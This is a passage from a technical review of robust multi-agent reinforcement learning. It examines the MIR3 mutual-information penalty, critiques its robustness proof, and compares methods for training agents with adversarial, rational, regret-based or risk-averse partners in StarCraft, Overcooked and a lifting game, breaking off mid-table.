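Here $H(a \mid h)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the history is known. Suppose that an agent sees a teammate point left or right with equal probability, and then goes left or right itself. In nats, the two quantities are:

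| What the agent does | Entropy $H(a \mid h)$ | Mutual information $I(h;a)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the signal | 0 | 0.693 |
| Copies it with 10% errors | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 0.693 | 0 |
| Ignores it and always goes left | 0 | 0 |

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for acting randomly, so an agent that always goes left gets no more reward from it than one that copies its teammate. A mutual information penalty treats acting randomly and always going left alike, because both ignore the teammate's signal. An agent trained with this penalty can act deterministically as long as its actions don't depend on what it observes.

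*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) had already penalized single agents for each bit of information they took from their observations, except for what they could have predicted. In a driving simulation, these agents overtook less and left more space to the car in front, because overtaking requires precise information about other cars. When an attacker disturbed a simulated four-legged robot, agents that used three or more bits per observation ended up on their backs, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

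Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that if an agent takes at most $C$ nats of information from its observations over an episode, it loses at most $\sqrt{C/2}$ times the maximum return when it stops observing and relies on its predictions. For $C = 0.02$, that is 10% of the maximum. However, agents that use little information often get lower returns in the training task, a tradeoff the researchers think is probably unavoidable.

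In a team, an agent's history also reflects what its teammates have done. This gives the best theoretical argument for MIR3. Let $m$ be the attacker's behaviour. It can influence a defender's action only through what the defender observes, and the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

$$I(m; a) \le I(h; a).$$

If a defender's action carries 0.1 nats of information about its history, it carries at most 0.1 nats about the attacker. This bound holds for every possible attacker, so nobody has to list the threat scenarios. But both quantities must be measured while the attacker is present, and MIR3 measures the information in normal play.

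### The MIR3 algorithm

MIR3 changes only the reward, so it works with any backbone. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Let the agents play a normal episode and store their histories and actions.
2. Use the stored data to update an estimator of mutual information.
3. Estimate $I(h_i; a_i)$ for each agent $i$ and add up the results.
4. Subtract $\lambda$ times the total from the team's reward.
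5. Update the critics and policies with MADDPG, QMIX or MAPPO as usual.

The exact information is too hard to calculate, because a history has many dimensions. Li, Xu and colleagues use an existing estimator called CLUB, which trains a network $T(a \mid h)$ to predict the action from the history and then computes

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{h,a}\big[\ln T(a \mid h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[\ln T(a' \mid h)\big].$$

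Here $a$ is the action that followed the history $h$, and $a'$ is an action drawn at random from the whole data set. If the history determines the action, the network gives the real action a much higher probability than the random one, and the estimate is large.

With a perfect predictor, CLUB never underestimates the true mutual information, but it can greatly overestimate it. In the signal example, CLUB gives 0.879 nats instead of 0.368 when the error rate is 10%, and 2.25 instead of 0.637 when it is 1%. The estimate grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. MIR3 therefore penalises confident reactions much more heavily than its formula suggests.

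The sum of the agents' estimates is still an upper bound, because the information in the team's joint action never exceeds the sum of the individual values. As a shortcut for large teams, the journal version also proposes a single estimate based on the global state $s$ and the joint action. Li, Xu and colleagues claim that $I(s; a)$ is an upper bound on $I(h; a)$, because the state contains more information than the histories.

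The inequality should be reversed to $I(s; a) \le I(h; a)$. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because agents choose their actions from their histories, so the state can be related to the actions only through those histories. Suppose a teammate points left or right at the start of an episode, and the current state keeps no trace of the signal. If a defender remembers the signal and copies it later, its action shares 0.693 nats of information with its history but none with the state. A penalty based on the state would therefore not discourage the defender from following what a teammate did earlier. The published pseudocode avoids this problem by using individual histories.

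Other MARL researchers have used mutual information for the opposite purpose, rewarding agents for influencing one another so that they coordinate better. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that this kind of coordination can spread one agent's failure to the rest of the team.

### Bottleneck and action prior

Li, Xu and colleagues give two explanations of why the penalty should help. The first is that it acts as an information bottleneck, which keeps only as much of the input as the task requires. For example, an agent that has overfitted to its teammates may always wait for another robot to move first. The penalty removes this habit if the habit adds little to the reward.

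Suppose an agent earns 10 in normal play by following its partner along one of two equally common routes, and 9.9 by always taking the same route. An attacker can lead a follower into a trap, where it earns 0, while the fixed route still earns 5. Following carries 0.693 nats, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty lowers its score to about 9.86, and the agent learns to take the fixed route. If following earned 12, however, the agent would stop following only if $\lambda$ were above about 3. Whether the agent follows therefore depends on how much information it uses and how much that helps in normal play, not on how much an attacker could exploit it.

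The second explanation treats the penalty as an action prior, a general preference for some actions over others. Mutual information is also the average KL divergence between what an agent does after a particular history and what it does on average:

$$I(h; a) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid h) \,\|\, p(a)\big)\big].$$

*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) derives the same expression from a KL penalty against a reference policy. If a learner may choose the reference policy as well as its own, the best reference is the learner's average behaviour, and the penalty becomes mutual information. An entropy bonus, by contrast, corresponds to a reference policy that gives every action the same probability.

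In StarCraft, advancing and attacking are useful in most situations, while concentrating fire on one enemy or retreating between shots is useful only in some. A prior learned from normal play favours the generally useful actions, so an agent confused by an attacker should fall back on those.

This second explanation also connects MIR3 to the proven results about rewards. If the reference policy is held fixed, the identity of Brekelmans and colleagues applies, and the penalty protects against a limited set of reward changes. But the protection is tiny at the weights used in practice, while a hostile teammate can make the team lose the whole battle. For an agent that copies a signal with 10% errors, a weight of 0.0005 covers a worst-case change of about 0.0003 in the reward for copying and 0.0008 in the reward for the other action.

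### The proof

Li, Xu and colleagues also present a proof that MIR3 maximises a lower bound on robustness. They start from the mixed objective, the normal return plus the average worst-case return, and add an entropy bonus to both parts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[r_t + H(a_t \mid h_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[r_t + H(a_t \mid h_t)\big]\Big].$$

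The bonus comes from control as inference, a framework that treats good behaviour as something to infer, with each unit of reward making a course of events exponentially more likely. Their main proposition is

$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[r_t - \lambda I(h_t; a_t)\big].$$

Only normal play appears on the right, so agents can maximise this bound without ever meeting an attacker. The proof has three steps:

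1. **Relate the attackers to the defenders.** In this framework, an optimal defender chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$ and an optimal attacker with probabilities proportional to $e^{-Q}$. The logarithms of their probabilities are therefore opposite, apart from a term that the proof treats as a constant and ignores.
2. **Simplify the attack.** The proof changes the sign of the defenders' log-probabilities, drops the rewards earned under attack, and assumes that histories are uniformly distributed when averaged over all threat scenarios. What remains of the attack is $-H(a)$.
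3. **Combine the entropies.** Adding $H(a \mid h)$ from normal play gives $H(a \mid h) - H(a) = -I(h; a)$.

Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that histories may not be uniformly distributed in practice, and the preprint adds that the bound can be loose. They defend the assumption by arguing that it leaves out no threat scenario and is common in research on learning from recorded data. They also point out that MIR3 did better than other methods even though their tests violated the assumption, since only one or two agents were attackers.

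The proof has two further problems that the paper does not discuss. First, the term ignored in the first step is not constant. With two actions, the attacker's probabilities are the defender's in reverse order, so their log-probabilities for either action add up to $\ln(0.9 \times 0.1) \approx -2.41$ where the defender is 90% sure of its action, but to $\ln(0.5 \times 0.5) \approx -1.39$ where it is undecided. Second, one entropy in the third step comes from normal histories and the other from histories under attack, but mutual information requires both to come from the same distribution.

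Dropping the rewards earned under attack is a more serious problem. It is valid only if those rewards are not negative on average. But if rewards are never negative and actions are discrete, as in StarCraft, the bound is true for a trivial reason. The entropy of a discrete action is never negative, so the attack part of $J$ is at least zero. Mutual information is never negative either, and therefore

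$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[r_t] \;\ge\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[r_t - \lambda I(h_t; a_t)\big].$$

The middle expression is the ordinary training objective. It is a tighter lower bound than the expression with the penalty, so the proposition does not justify adding the penalty. The same inequality would hold for any other non-negative penalty, such as one on the distance the agents travel.

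The lifting game shows that the bound is a poor measure of robustness. Suppose working alone earns 6 instead of 4, both in normal play and under attack. Always lifting earns 10 in normal play and 0 under attack, so working alone scores higher on the mixed objective, by 12 to 10. But neither policy uses any information, so the bound is 10 for lifting and 6 for working alone at every value of $\lambda$, and a team that maximises it will lift.

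Adding a constant to every reward to make negative rewards positive doesn't repair the argument, because dropping the attack rewards then amounts to assuming that the team gets the lowest possible reward at every step of an attack, whatever its policy. A bound built on that assumption doesn't distinguish a team that copes with attackers from one that collapses. With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, so the trivial argument no longer works. But probability densities can also exceed 1, so the change of sign in the second step can fail too.

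The journal version also proves that repeated updates converge to the value of a fixed policy with a fixed penalty, but in MIR3 both the policy and the penalty change during training.

### Rare signals and necessary reactions

The data-processing inequality supports MIR3 better than the proof does, but it applies only to information measured during an attack. Suppose that in normal play a teammate signals a retreat at one step in a thousand, and a defender retreats only in response. The defender's action then carries only 0.008 nats of information, so the penalty hardly discourages it from obeying, even though an attacker could send the signal at every step. If training covered all histories evenly, the signal would be common and the penalty for obeying it would be larger. The uniform coverage assumption therefore matters for the method as well as the proof, and there is no reason to expect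 normal training to satisfy it.

Penalising reactions also does not reduce reliance on teammates. An agent that always lifts depends entirely on its partner for its reward, but it incurs no penalty because its action carries no information. In the lifting game with a signal, lifting only after the signal earns slightly less than always lifting when the partner is loyal, but earns 3.6 instead of 0 when the partner is faulty. Ordinary training would still favour always lifting, and so would MIR3, which also penalises the signal-based rule for the 0.325 nats of information it carries in normal play.

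MIR3 conflicts directly with methods that infer trust. The belief-based defences EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL need agents to notice unusual behaviour and change their own in response, and MIR3 penalises such changes. Its supporters can reply that an attacker can exploit these reactions as easily as a defender can benefit from them. In many tasks, a team that carries on with sensible actions will do well enough.

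### Tests against attackers

The main tests used six StarCraft tasks from SMAC, with MADDPG and QMIX as backbones. As in the StarCraft test of EIR-MAPPO, the team had an extra ally, because the original tasks became unwinnable when an attacker controlled one agent. The researchers trained each team with five random seeds and replaced each agent in turn with a test-time attacker.

MIR3 earned more reward under attack than M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and RoM-Q in all six tasks, with whichever backbones those methods supported. Without an attack, it performed as well as the ordinary algorithms or slightly better. MIR3 again came first when the researchers added another ally and a second attacker, as in five Marines against three. These results are convincing evidence that the method works in these tasks, because each attacker had learned to exploit the particular team it faced. MIR3 also did well under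 several non-hostile disturbances and added relatively little training time.

Recordings of the battles fit the idea that MIR3 agents are harder to mislead. With MADDPG, the attacker lured undefended agents forward, and they died without shooting. Agents trained with other robust methods were rarely misled, but they no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy. MIR3 agents avoided both mistakes. With QMIX, the attacker could still draw MIR3 agents back and forth, though less than other agents. In a larger battle of nine Marines against eight, even agents trained with the MADDPG version of MIR3 sometimes failed to attack the same enemy.

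The extra ally suits MIR3 especially well because a team with a spare member can often win by ignoring the attacker, which the penalty encourages. The tests are weaker evidence of how it would perform on tasks like lifting, where every member is needed and the others must change their plans if one fails.

For continuous control, the researchers simulated swarms of four-rotor drones and used MAPPO as the base algorithm, which allowed a comparison with EIR-MAPPO. EIR-MAPPO did well but earned less reward than MIR3 with one or two attackers. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that EIR-MAPPO identified unreliable agents correctly but had too many threat scenarios to learn a good response to each.

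That explanation is plausible for two attackers but less so for one. The original EIR-MAPPO allows for only one attacker, which leaves few scenarios. If the researchers trained that version, a second attacker would also have violated its assumptions.

### Ten robots in an arena

In the last test, ten small wheeled robots had to gather in one place while one of them worked against the rest. Teams trained with MADDPG had learned in simulation to form a tight group and wait for the others. This works when every robot comes, but the attacker never came, so they waited indefinitely. MIR3 agents chased the attacker instead, although they had never faced one in training.

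The preprint presents the chase as clear evidence that MIR3 suppresses misleading correlations. The penalty may well have removed the habit of waiting. But chasing a teammate is also a strong reaction to its behaviour, so a general reluctance to react cannot fully explain the chase.

The researchers then transferred the policies to real robots in a two-by-two-metre arena and ran each method ten times. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best alternative. Several MADDPG robots failed to join the group, and the attacker misled one or more robots with the other methods. The MIR3 robots gathered reliably, though they did not chase the attacker as they had in simulation.

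Tests on real hardware are rare in this field, and this one shows that the benefit can survive friction, collisions and inaccurate sensors. But all ten runs started from the same positions, so they show how much the results vary with physical noise, not with starting position. The attacker's policy also came from simulation, and one trained on the real robots might have done more damage.

### Choosing the penalty weight

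MIR3's results depend heavily on the weight $\lambda$. In the battle of four Marines against three with MADDPG, raising $\lambda$ to as much as 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved ordinary teamwork, but both collapsed at higher values. Li, Xu and colleagues explain that the agents could then no longer use any information from their histories. They set $\lambda$ to 0.0005 for StarCraft with MADDPG, 0.0001 with QMIX and 0.00005 for the gathering task. Replacing CLUB with other estimators gave somewhat weaker but still reasonable protection.

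The limit is surprisingly low if the penalty measures mutual information. Each Marine in this battle has nine possible actions, so its action can carry at most $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats. At a weight of 0.0005, four Marines could lose at most 0.0044 per step, or 0.66 over the longest permitted battle of 150 steps. On the benchmark's usual scale, a win is worth about 20. Even at twice the weight, a penalty on the true mutual information would be too small to make the agents ignore what they see. The limit is probably this low because CLUB greatly overestimates the information in confident actions, as it does in the signal example. If so, the best weight depends on the estimator as well as the task, and a designer cannot derive it from the rewards alone.

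The researchers still used an attack to choose the weight. They settled on 0.0005 by comparing performance with and without the attack, on a map that was also one of their six test tasks. A designer with no attacker to test against could still avoid the collapse, because ordinary teamwork fails at the same point, but could not tell from normal play alone which of the smaller weights gives the most protection.

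The preprint concedes that max-min training may work better than MIR3 when a task has only one or very few threat scenarios. If a designer knows that only one robot is exposed to tampering, for example, an attacker can use the whole training budget to learn how to exploit that robot's position, and the defenders can learn specific responses. MIR3 would not use that knowledge, so the defenders would learn the same general caution as before.

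## Preparing for plausible partners instead of hostile ones

MIR3 trains agents without attackers but still evaluates them mainly by how well they perform against one. Other researchers question that test. A deployed agent will mostly work with people, robots from another maker or newer versions of its old teammates. These partners may have unfamiliar habits, lack skill or make mistakes, but they are trying to complete the task rather than do the most damage.

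Suppose one partner in a hundred holds back in the lifting game. A defender that prepares for the worst case works alone and earns 4 every time, while one that always lifts earns 9.9 on average.

### Cooperation without rehearsal

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with teammates it has never met. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) lists the usual assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the learner controls only itself and its copies, and all agents share at least part of the objective. The last assumption excludes attackers by definition. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most researchers go further and give all teammates exactly the same reward.

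Zero-shot coordination is a closely related problem, which *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) defines as collaboration with previously unseen partners, including people and independently trained agents. Some methods for this problem try to stop agents from inventing arbitrary conventions. Other-Play, for example, randomly relabels interchangeable features of the game, such as the card colours in Hanabi, for one of the two partners during training. A hint whose meaning depends on a particular colour then fails, so the agents have to find conventions a stranger could also find.

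This helps only with conventions that rest on such symmetries. People also have habits that can't be predicted from symmetries, and many researchers therefore train their agent with a large and varied set of partners instead.

### How to produce variety

The standard test is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, which earns the team 20 points. A cook can block its partner's way or wait for help that its partner never gives.

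The simplest way to get different partners is to train several teams from different random seeds. Fictitious co-play, a widely used baseline, also saves copies of each partner from earlier in its training, so the agent also trains with beginners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) builds a population of 16 partners by combining this with an explicit reward for different styles of play. Villin and colleagues vary how heavily each partner weighs losses and the other player's reward. E3T, which needs less computation, builds partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions.

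A common measure of style is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For $n$ partners with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and average policy $\bar\pi$, its value for a single decision is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n H(\pi_i).$$

If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, the divergence is 0.693 nats. If both choose by coin toss, it is zero, because the divergence measures how much the partners differ from each other, not how random each one is.

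Such differences may not matter to the agent, because two cooks who carry onions by different routes can need the same help. Other methods therefore look for partners that call for different responses. They count two partners as different if each scores high with its own training partner but low with the other's.

### What varied partners teach

*PopGen* (2026) shows how narrow an agent's skills can be when its training partners lack the right variety. It paired agents with cooks that do only part of the job. When the partner served soup but never fetched an onion, an agent trained only with copies of itself put no onions in the pot, while PopPlay, the paper's own method, added about five per episode. When the partner filled the pot but did not start it, the self-trained agent picked up dishes 22 times per episode and never served a soup. PopPlay also did poorly with this partner, serving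 0.7 soups per episode. The agent trained by fictitious co-play served none, so varying the training partners' seeds and skill levels had not produced this kind of partner.

Varying both the kitchen layout and the partner also seems to help. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports better results than existing methods across the five original Overcooked layouts, both when paired with independently trained agents and when paired with human proxies (networks trained to imitate recorded human play).

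*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents generally scored lower with people than with other artificial agents, and attributes this to differences in the participants' experience of the game. The paper's own agents, which had trained with varied and deliberately imperfect partners, coordinated robustly with people and got in their way less often.

*JaxAHT* (2026) compared ad hoc teamwork algorithms with equal computing budgets in Overcooked, Hanabi and a foraging game, and none consistently performed best. Building an explicit model of the partner helped mainly when partners had distinct roles. Agents can also learn to probe a new partner to discover which conventions it can follow, as in *ConventionPlay* (2026).

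### Why difficult partners become saboteurs

A random population may miss the partners that an agent most needs to practise with. One alternative is to search for partners that lower the agent's score. In a competitive game such as chess, searching for ways to beat an opponent exposes real weaknesses, but in a cooperative game the easiest way to lower a partner's score is to stop cooperating.

Adversarial diversity, a method for generating varied partners, can produce agents that sabotage strangers. It trains a population to score well with their own training partners and badly with everyone else. In a small Overcooked kitchen, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* found that such agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. The agents stood in front of the dish dispenser when they met a stranger, which made it look as though they had learned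 incompatible conventions. Agents trained with CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent this, scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with others, and blocked the dispenser in the same way.

Partners that block the agent look different from other partners but don't help it learn, because an agent that cannot reach the dishes earns nothing whatever it tries. Researchers have tried to search for difficult partners while excluding saboteurs by requiring partners to be rational, requiring them to be competent, or searching only within a fixed population.

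### Partners that have to be rational

Rational policy gradient (RPG) requires every difficult partner to be a best response to someone. If $U(\pi, \rho)$ is the team's return when the agent follows $\pi$ and its partner follows $\rho$, the search becomes

$$\min_\rho U(\pi, \rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi',$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of policies that earn the most with $\pi'$. The partner may be the wrong one for this agent, but it must be the right one for some other agent.

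Suppose an agent and its partner earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't, and the partner can also end the game with a loss of 1. An unrestricted adversary always ends the game, but a rational one never does, because ending it is never the best reply to the agent's strategy. The rational adversary instead chooses whichever side the agent chooses less often, so the agent learns to choose both sides equally often, which earns it 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

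It is hard to check directly whether a partner is a best response to someone. RPG therefore gives each difficult partner a private training companion, called a manipulator, and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the partner and train the copy for a few steps with its manipulator, to raise the reward they share.
2. Let the updated copy play with the agent, and measure how badly they do.
3. Adjust the manipulator so that the training in step 1 would have produced a more difficult partner.
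4. Train the real partner for one step with the adjusted manipulator.

The partner always tries to do well, and the manipulator influences what it learns to do well at. The partner does a small share of its training with the agent, so that it doesn't fail merely because the agent is unfamiliar.

In the small kitchen, the population trained in this way scored 240 both with its own partners and with the others, so the kitchen evidently leaves little room for real differences in style. But RPG found a weakness in an agent trained only with copies of itself. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise, and its score fell from 240 to 4.6 with a partner that moved anticlockwise.

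The benefit depends on which rational partners the agent practises with. In a game where both players must bring coins of the same colour, an agent trained with copies of itself scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 with a rational partner chosen to cause high regret. An agent trained with high-regret partners scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 with such a partner. A population trained for variety, also with RPG, scored 0.25 in the high-regret test, hardly better than the self-trained agent.

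RPG has to differentiate through the partners' learning steps. Its version of adversarial diversity took about three times as long as the ordinary version and six times as long as self-play. There is also no proof that the partners end up rational.

Rationality can also be a weak requirement. In the lifting game, holding back is a best response to a defender that works alone, because the team then earns 4 whatever the partner does. The constraint therefore still allows a partner that holds back, and the cautious answer stays the same. Holding back becomes irrational only if the partner has to allow for some chance that the defender will lift.

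### Regret and competence

Another remedy changes what counts as difficult. A partner that ruins every episode produces a low return but no regret, since no other choice by the agent would have helped. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, therefore search for partners with high regret:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi, \rho) = U(\mathrm{BR}(\rho), \rho) - U(\pi, \rho).$$

But choosing partners by regret alone doesn't exclude saboteurs. If the defender always lifts, a partner that also lifts causes no regret, while one that holds back causes a regret of 4, because the defender should have worked alone. The search would therefore choose the partner that holds back.

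Wang and colleagues add a reward for competence, meaning how well the partner could do with its ideal companion. The search then maximises $\mathrm{CR}(\pi,\rho) + \lambda\, U(\mathrm{BR}(\rho),\rho)$. Let $R_{\max}$ be the best return that any partner can reach with its ideal companion, and $R_{\min}$ the lowest return that any partner can inflict on the current agent. The most competent partner scores at least $\lambda R_{\max}$, so the partner that wins the search must score at least as much:

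$$(1+\lambda)\, U(\mathrm{BR}(\rho),\rho) - U(\pi,\rho) \ge \lambda R_{\max}.$$

Since $U(\pi,\rho)$ is at least $R_{\min}$, it follows that

$$U(\mathrm{BR}(\rho),\rho) \ge \frac{\lambda R_{\max} + R_{\min}}{1+\lambda}.$$

For a defender that always lifts, $R_{\max}$ is 10 and $R_{\min}$ is 0. A partner that holds back can reach only 4 even with its best possible partner, so any $\lambda$ above 2/3 excludes it. The defender then trains only with partners that lift and never learns to work alone. As with MARTA's penalty on faults, the designer uses a single number to set how much failure the agent prepares for.

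A partner can still pass this test and sabotage later. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. An ideal companion keeps its distance, so the chef appears competent from the start of the episode, yet nobody can do anything once it has stopped. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from all the states that the partner reaches, both with its ideal companion and with the agent in training. Each round has three steps:

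1. Train a new partner and its ideal companion to maximise this combined objective.
2. Add the partner to a collection that keeps all earlier ones.
3. Train the agent with partners drawn evenly from the collection.

In a five-step game where either player can end the episode at a loss, partners trained only to maximize regret almost always ended it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did.

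The main tests used foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unseen partners for each and the same amount of training for every method. The foraging scores are percentages of food collected, and the others are average returns:

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious co-play | Return-minimising partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 107.9 |
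| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 36.3 |

The last column shows agents trained with partners that tried only to minimise the return. This training did very badly in foraging and in Forced Coordination, where an agent earns nothing without help. It worked best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone.

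With human proxies, ROTATE matched or beat the strongest alternative in every kitchen. Its advantage was consistency. It always reached at least 61% of the score the proxies achieved with copies of themselves, while CoMeDi fell to 43% in one kitchen and the agent trained with return-minimising partners fell to 25% in another. Measuring competence in the more elaborate way mattered less in these tasks than in the five-step game. Checking competence only from the start of the episode closed part of the gap to the full method in four of the six tasks.

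Any method based on regret needs a good estimate of the best possible return with each partner. *JaxAHT* found that training an agent from scratch tends to underestimate this return. If the best return is 10 but the estimate is 7, an agent that earns 7 seems to have nothing left to learn. Wang and colleagues found errors in ROTATE's estimates but no consistent bias.

### The worst mixture of partners

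Villin and colleagues do not generate new partners during training. They keep a fixed population and ask how often the agent should meet each member. Let $\beta(\sigma)$ be the probability of meeting partner $\sigma$. Their minimax-Bayes approach solves

$$\max_\pi \min_\beta \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma).$$

For a fixed policy, the adversary minimises the agent's average return by always choosing the worst partner in the population. The solution is therefore the policy that maximises the agent's return with its worst partner. The adversary can only choose from the population, so sabotage can occur only if the population already contains a saboteur. In the lifting game, if every member lifts at least 70% of the time, lifting has a worst-case value of 7, and the agent lifts. If the population also includes one member that always holds back, the agent holds back too.

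The learning algorithm repeatedly estimates the agent's return with every partner, shifts probability towards the partners with low returns, and trains the agent on the resulting mixture. The regret version shifts probability towards partners with high regret instead.

A three-round prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Each player earns 4 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its victim 0. The nine training partners included one that always defects. Training to maximise the lowest return secured 3 points in the worst case, the most possible against constant defection. But with some partners the agent earned 9 points less than it could have, a shortfall called regret, because it had trained almost only against the defector and had not learned how to respond to cooperation. Training to minimise the largest regret reduced it to 3.79, with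 a worst-case return of 2.26. Training with all partners equally often gave the highest average return on those partners, 8.54, but a worst case of only 2.

The researchers then used a cooking game similar to Overcooked, with ten training partners and a separate population for testing. These are the results with the test partners, averaged over two kitchens and three training runs:

| Partners met in training | Average return | Return with worst partner | Largest regret |
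|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with the lowest return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Mixture with the highest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| All equally often | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Only its own copies | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Training on the mixture with the lowest return also gave the best average return on the training partners, 266.9 against 209.7 for equal exposure, although in theory equal exposure should do better on that measure. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mixture works like a curriculum, keeping the agent practising with partners it has not yet mastered. They also suspect that the regret-based approach did less well because their estimates of the best returns were too rough.

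They prove that the worst-case guarantee extends to new partners that resemble the training partners. If every new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than $\epsilon$ in total, the worst-case return over an episode of $T$ steps falls by less than $\epsilon T^2 r_{\max}/2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. In the prisoner's dilemma test, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, this bound is 11.25 out of a possible 15 points. The guaranteed worst case of 3 points could therefore disappear, although it did not fall in the experiment.

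### Partners that err and agents that dislike risk

A designer can also use a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more payoff. With the usual logit form, a player chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\epsilon u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and $\epsilon$ now measures how precisely the player responds to payoffs. If the defender is certain to lift, holding back lowers the partner's payoff by 10, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the partner lifts with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$.

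*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) adds a dislike of risk. A common version replaces the expected payoff with the entropic value

$$V_\tau(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = -\frac{1}{\tau} \ln \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[e^{-\tau u_i(\pi_i, a_{-i})}\big].$$

In a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium, every player $i$ maximises $V_\tau(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + H(\pi_i)/\epsilon$, given what the others do. $V_\tau$ is the ordinary average when $\tau$ is very small and the worst case when $\tau$ is very large.

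The entropic value can also be read as the outcome of a game against an imaginary adversary, who changes the partner's behaviour to minimise the agent's expected return plus a penalty of $1/\tau$ times the KL divergence from the original behaviour. The agent thus prepares for a partner somewhat worse than the one it expects. When the partner lifts with probability 0.731 and $\tau = 0.1$, the adversary lowers this probability to 0.5. The expected return from lifting falls from 7.31 to 5, and adding the penalty of 1.20 gives the entropic value of 6.20.

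*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this equilibrium is also easier to learn than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both go left and $\alpha$ if both go right. A rule that picks the better Nash equilibrium switches from left to right as $\alpha$ passes 1, so when $\alpha$ is near 1, a tiny error in an estimated payoff can reverse the policy. The paper proves that the policies it proposes change only in proportion to such errors.

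Their proof relies on the equilibrium being unique, which they say holds by construction, but it is unique only with enough noise or risk aversion. The same game with $\alpha = 1$, $\epsilon = 4$ and $\tau = 0.1$ has three equilibria, in which both agents go left about 98% of the time, about 2% of the time or half the time. With $\epsilon = 1$, only the last of these remains, and the agents fail to coordinate in half their attempts, so making the equilibrium unique can reduce coordination.

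The computational results also depend on conditions like these. Simple learning rules can find the equilibrium efficiently with enough risk aversion and enough noise, but risk aversion alone is not sufficient. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) proves that a form of Q-learning converges to this equilibrium in discounted two-player games. Gonzales and colleagues handle large state spaces by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Under this assumption, the average amount a player could gain by deviating shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, down to a level set by the approximation errors.

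In their experiments, two agents could hunt a stag together for a reward of 4 each or catch a hare alone for 2. The less cautious pairs hunted stags and earned about 60 per episode, while the most cautious caught hares and earned about 20. The cautious agents kept more of their return when the partner misbehaved, but even if they kept all 20, they would earn less than a pair that lost half of its 60.

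The results in Overcooked were more favourable. Moderate risk aversion barely reduced the score with the usual partner. When the partner repeated one fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80% of their return, while agents based on Nash equilibrium or on noise alone kept less than 40%. The risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much as their partners when paired with unfamiliar Nash agents, but this is weak evidence of how well the pair did together, since it only compares each agent's share of the reward.

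Risk aversion can increase cooperation in tasks where one agent can leave the work to the other. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) studies such tasks and proves that free-riding declines as risk aversion grows. The worst thing a partner can do in these tasks is stop working, so a cautious agent contributes more. In the lifting game, however, the agent's effort is wasted if its partner stops, so a cautious agent withdraws.

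### Decision rules in the lifting game

The rules can be compared directly on the lifting game. The entropic values assume a partner that lifts with probability 0.731.

| Rule | Lifting | Working alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 0 | 4 | Work alone |
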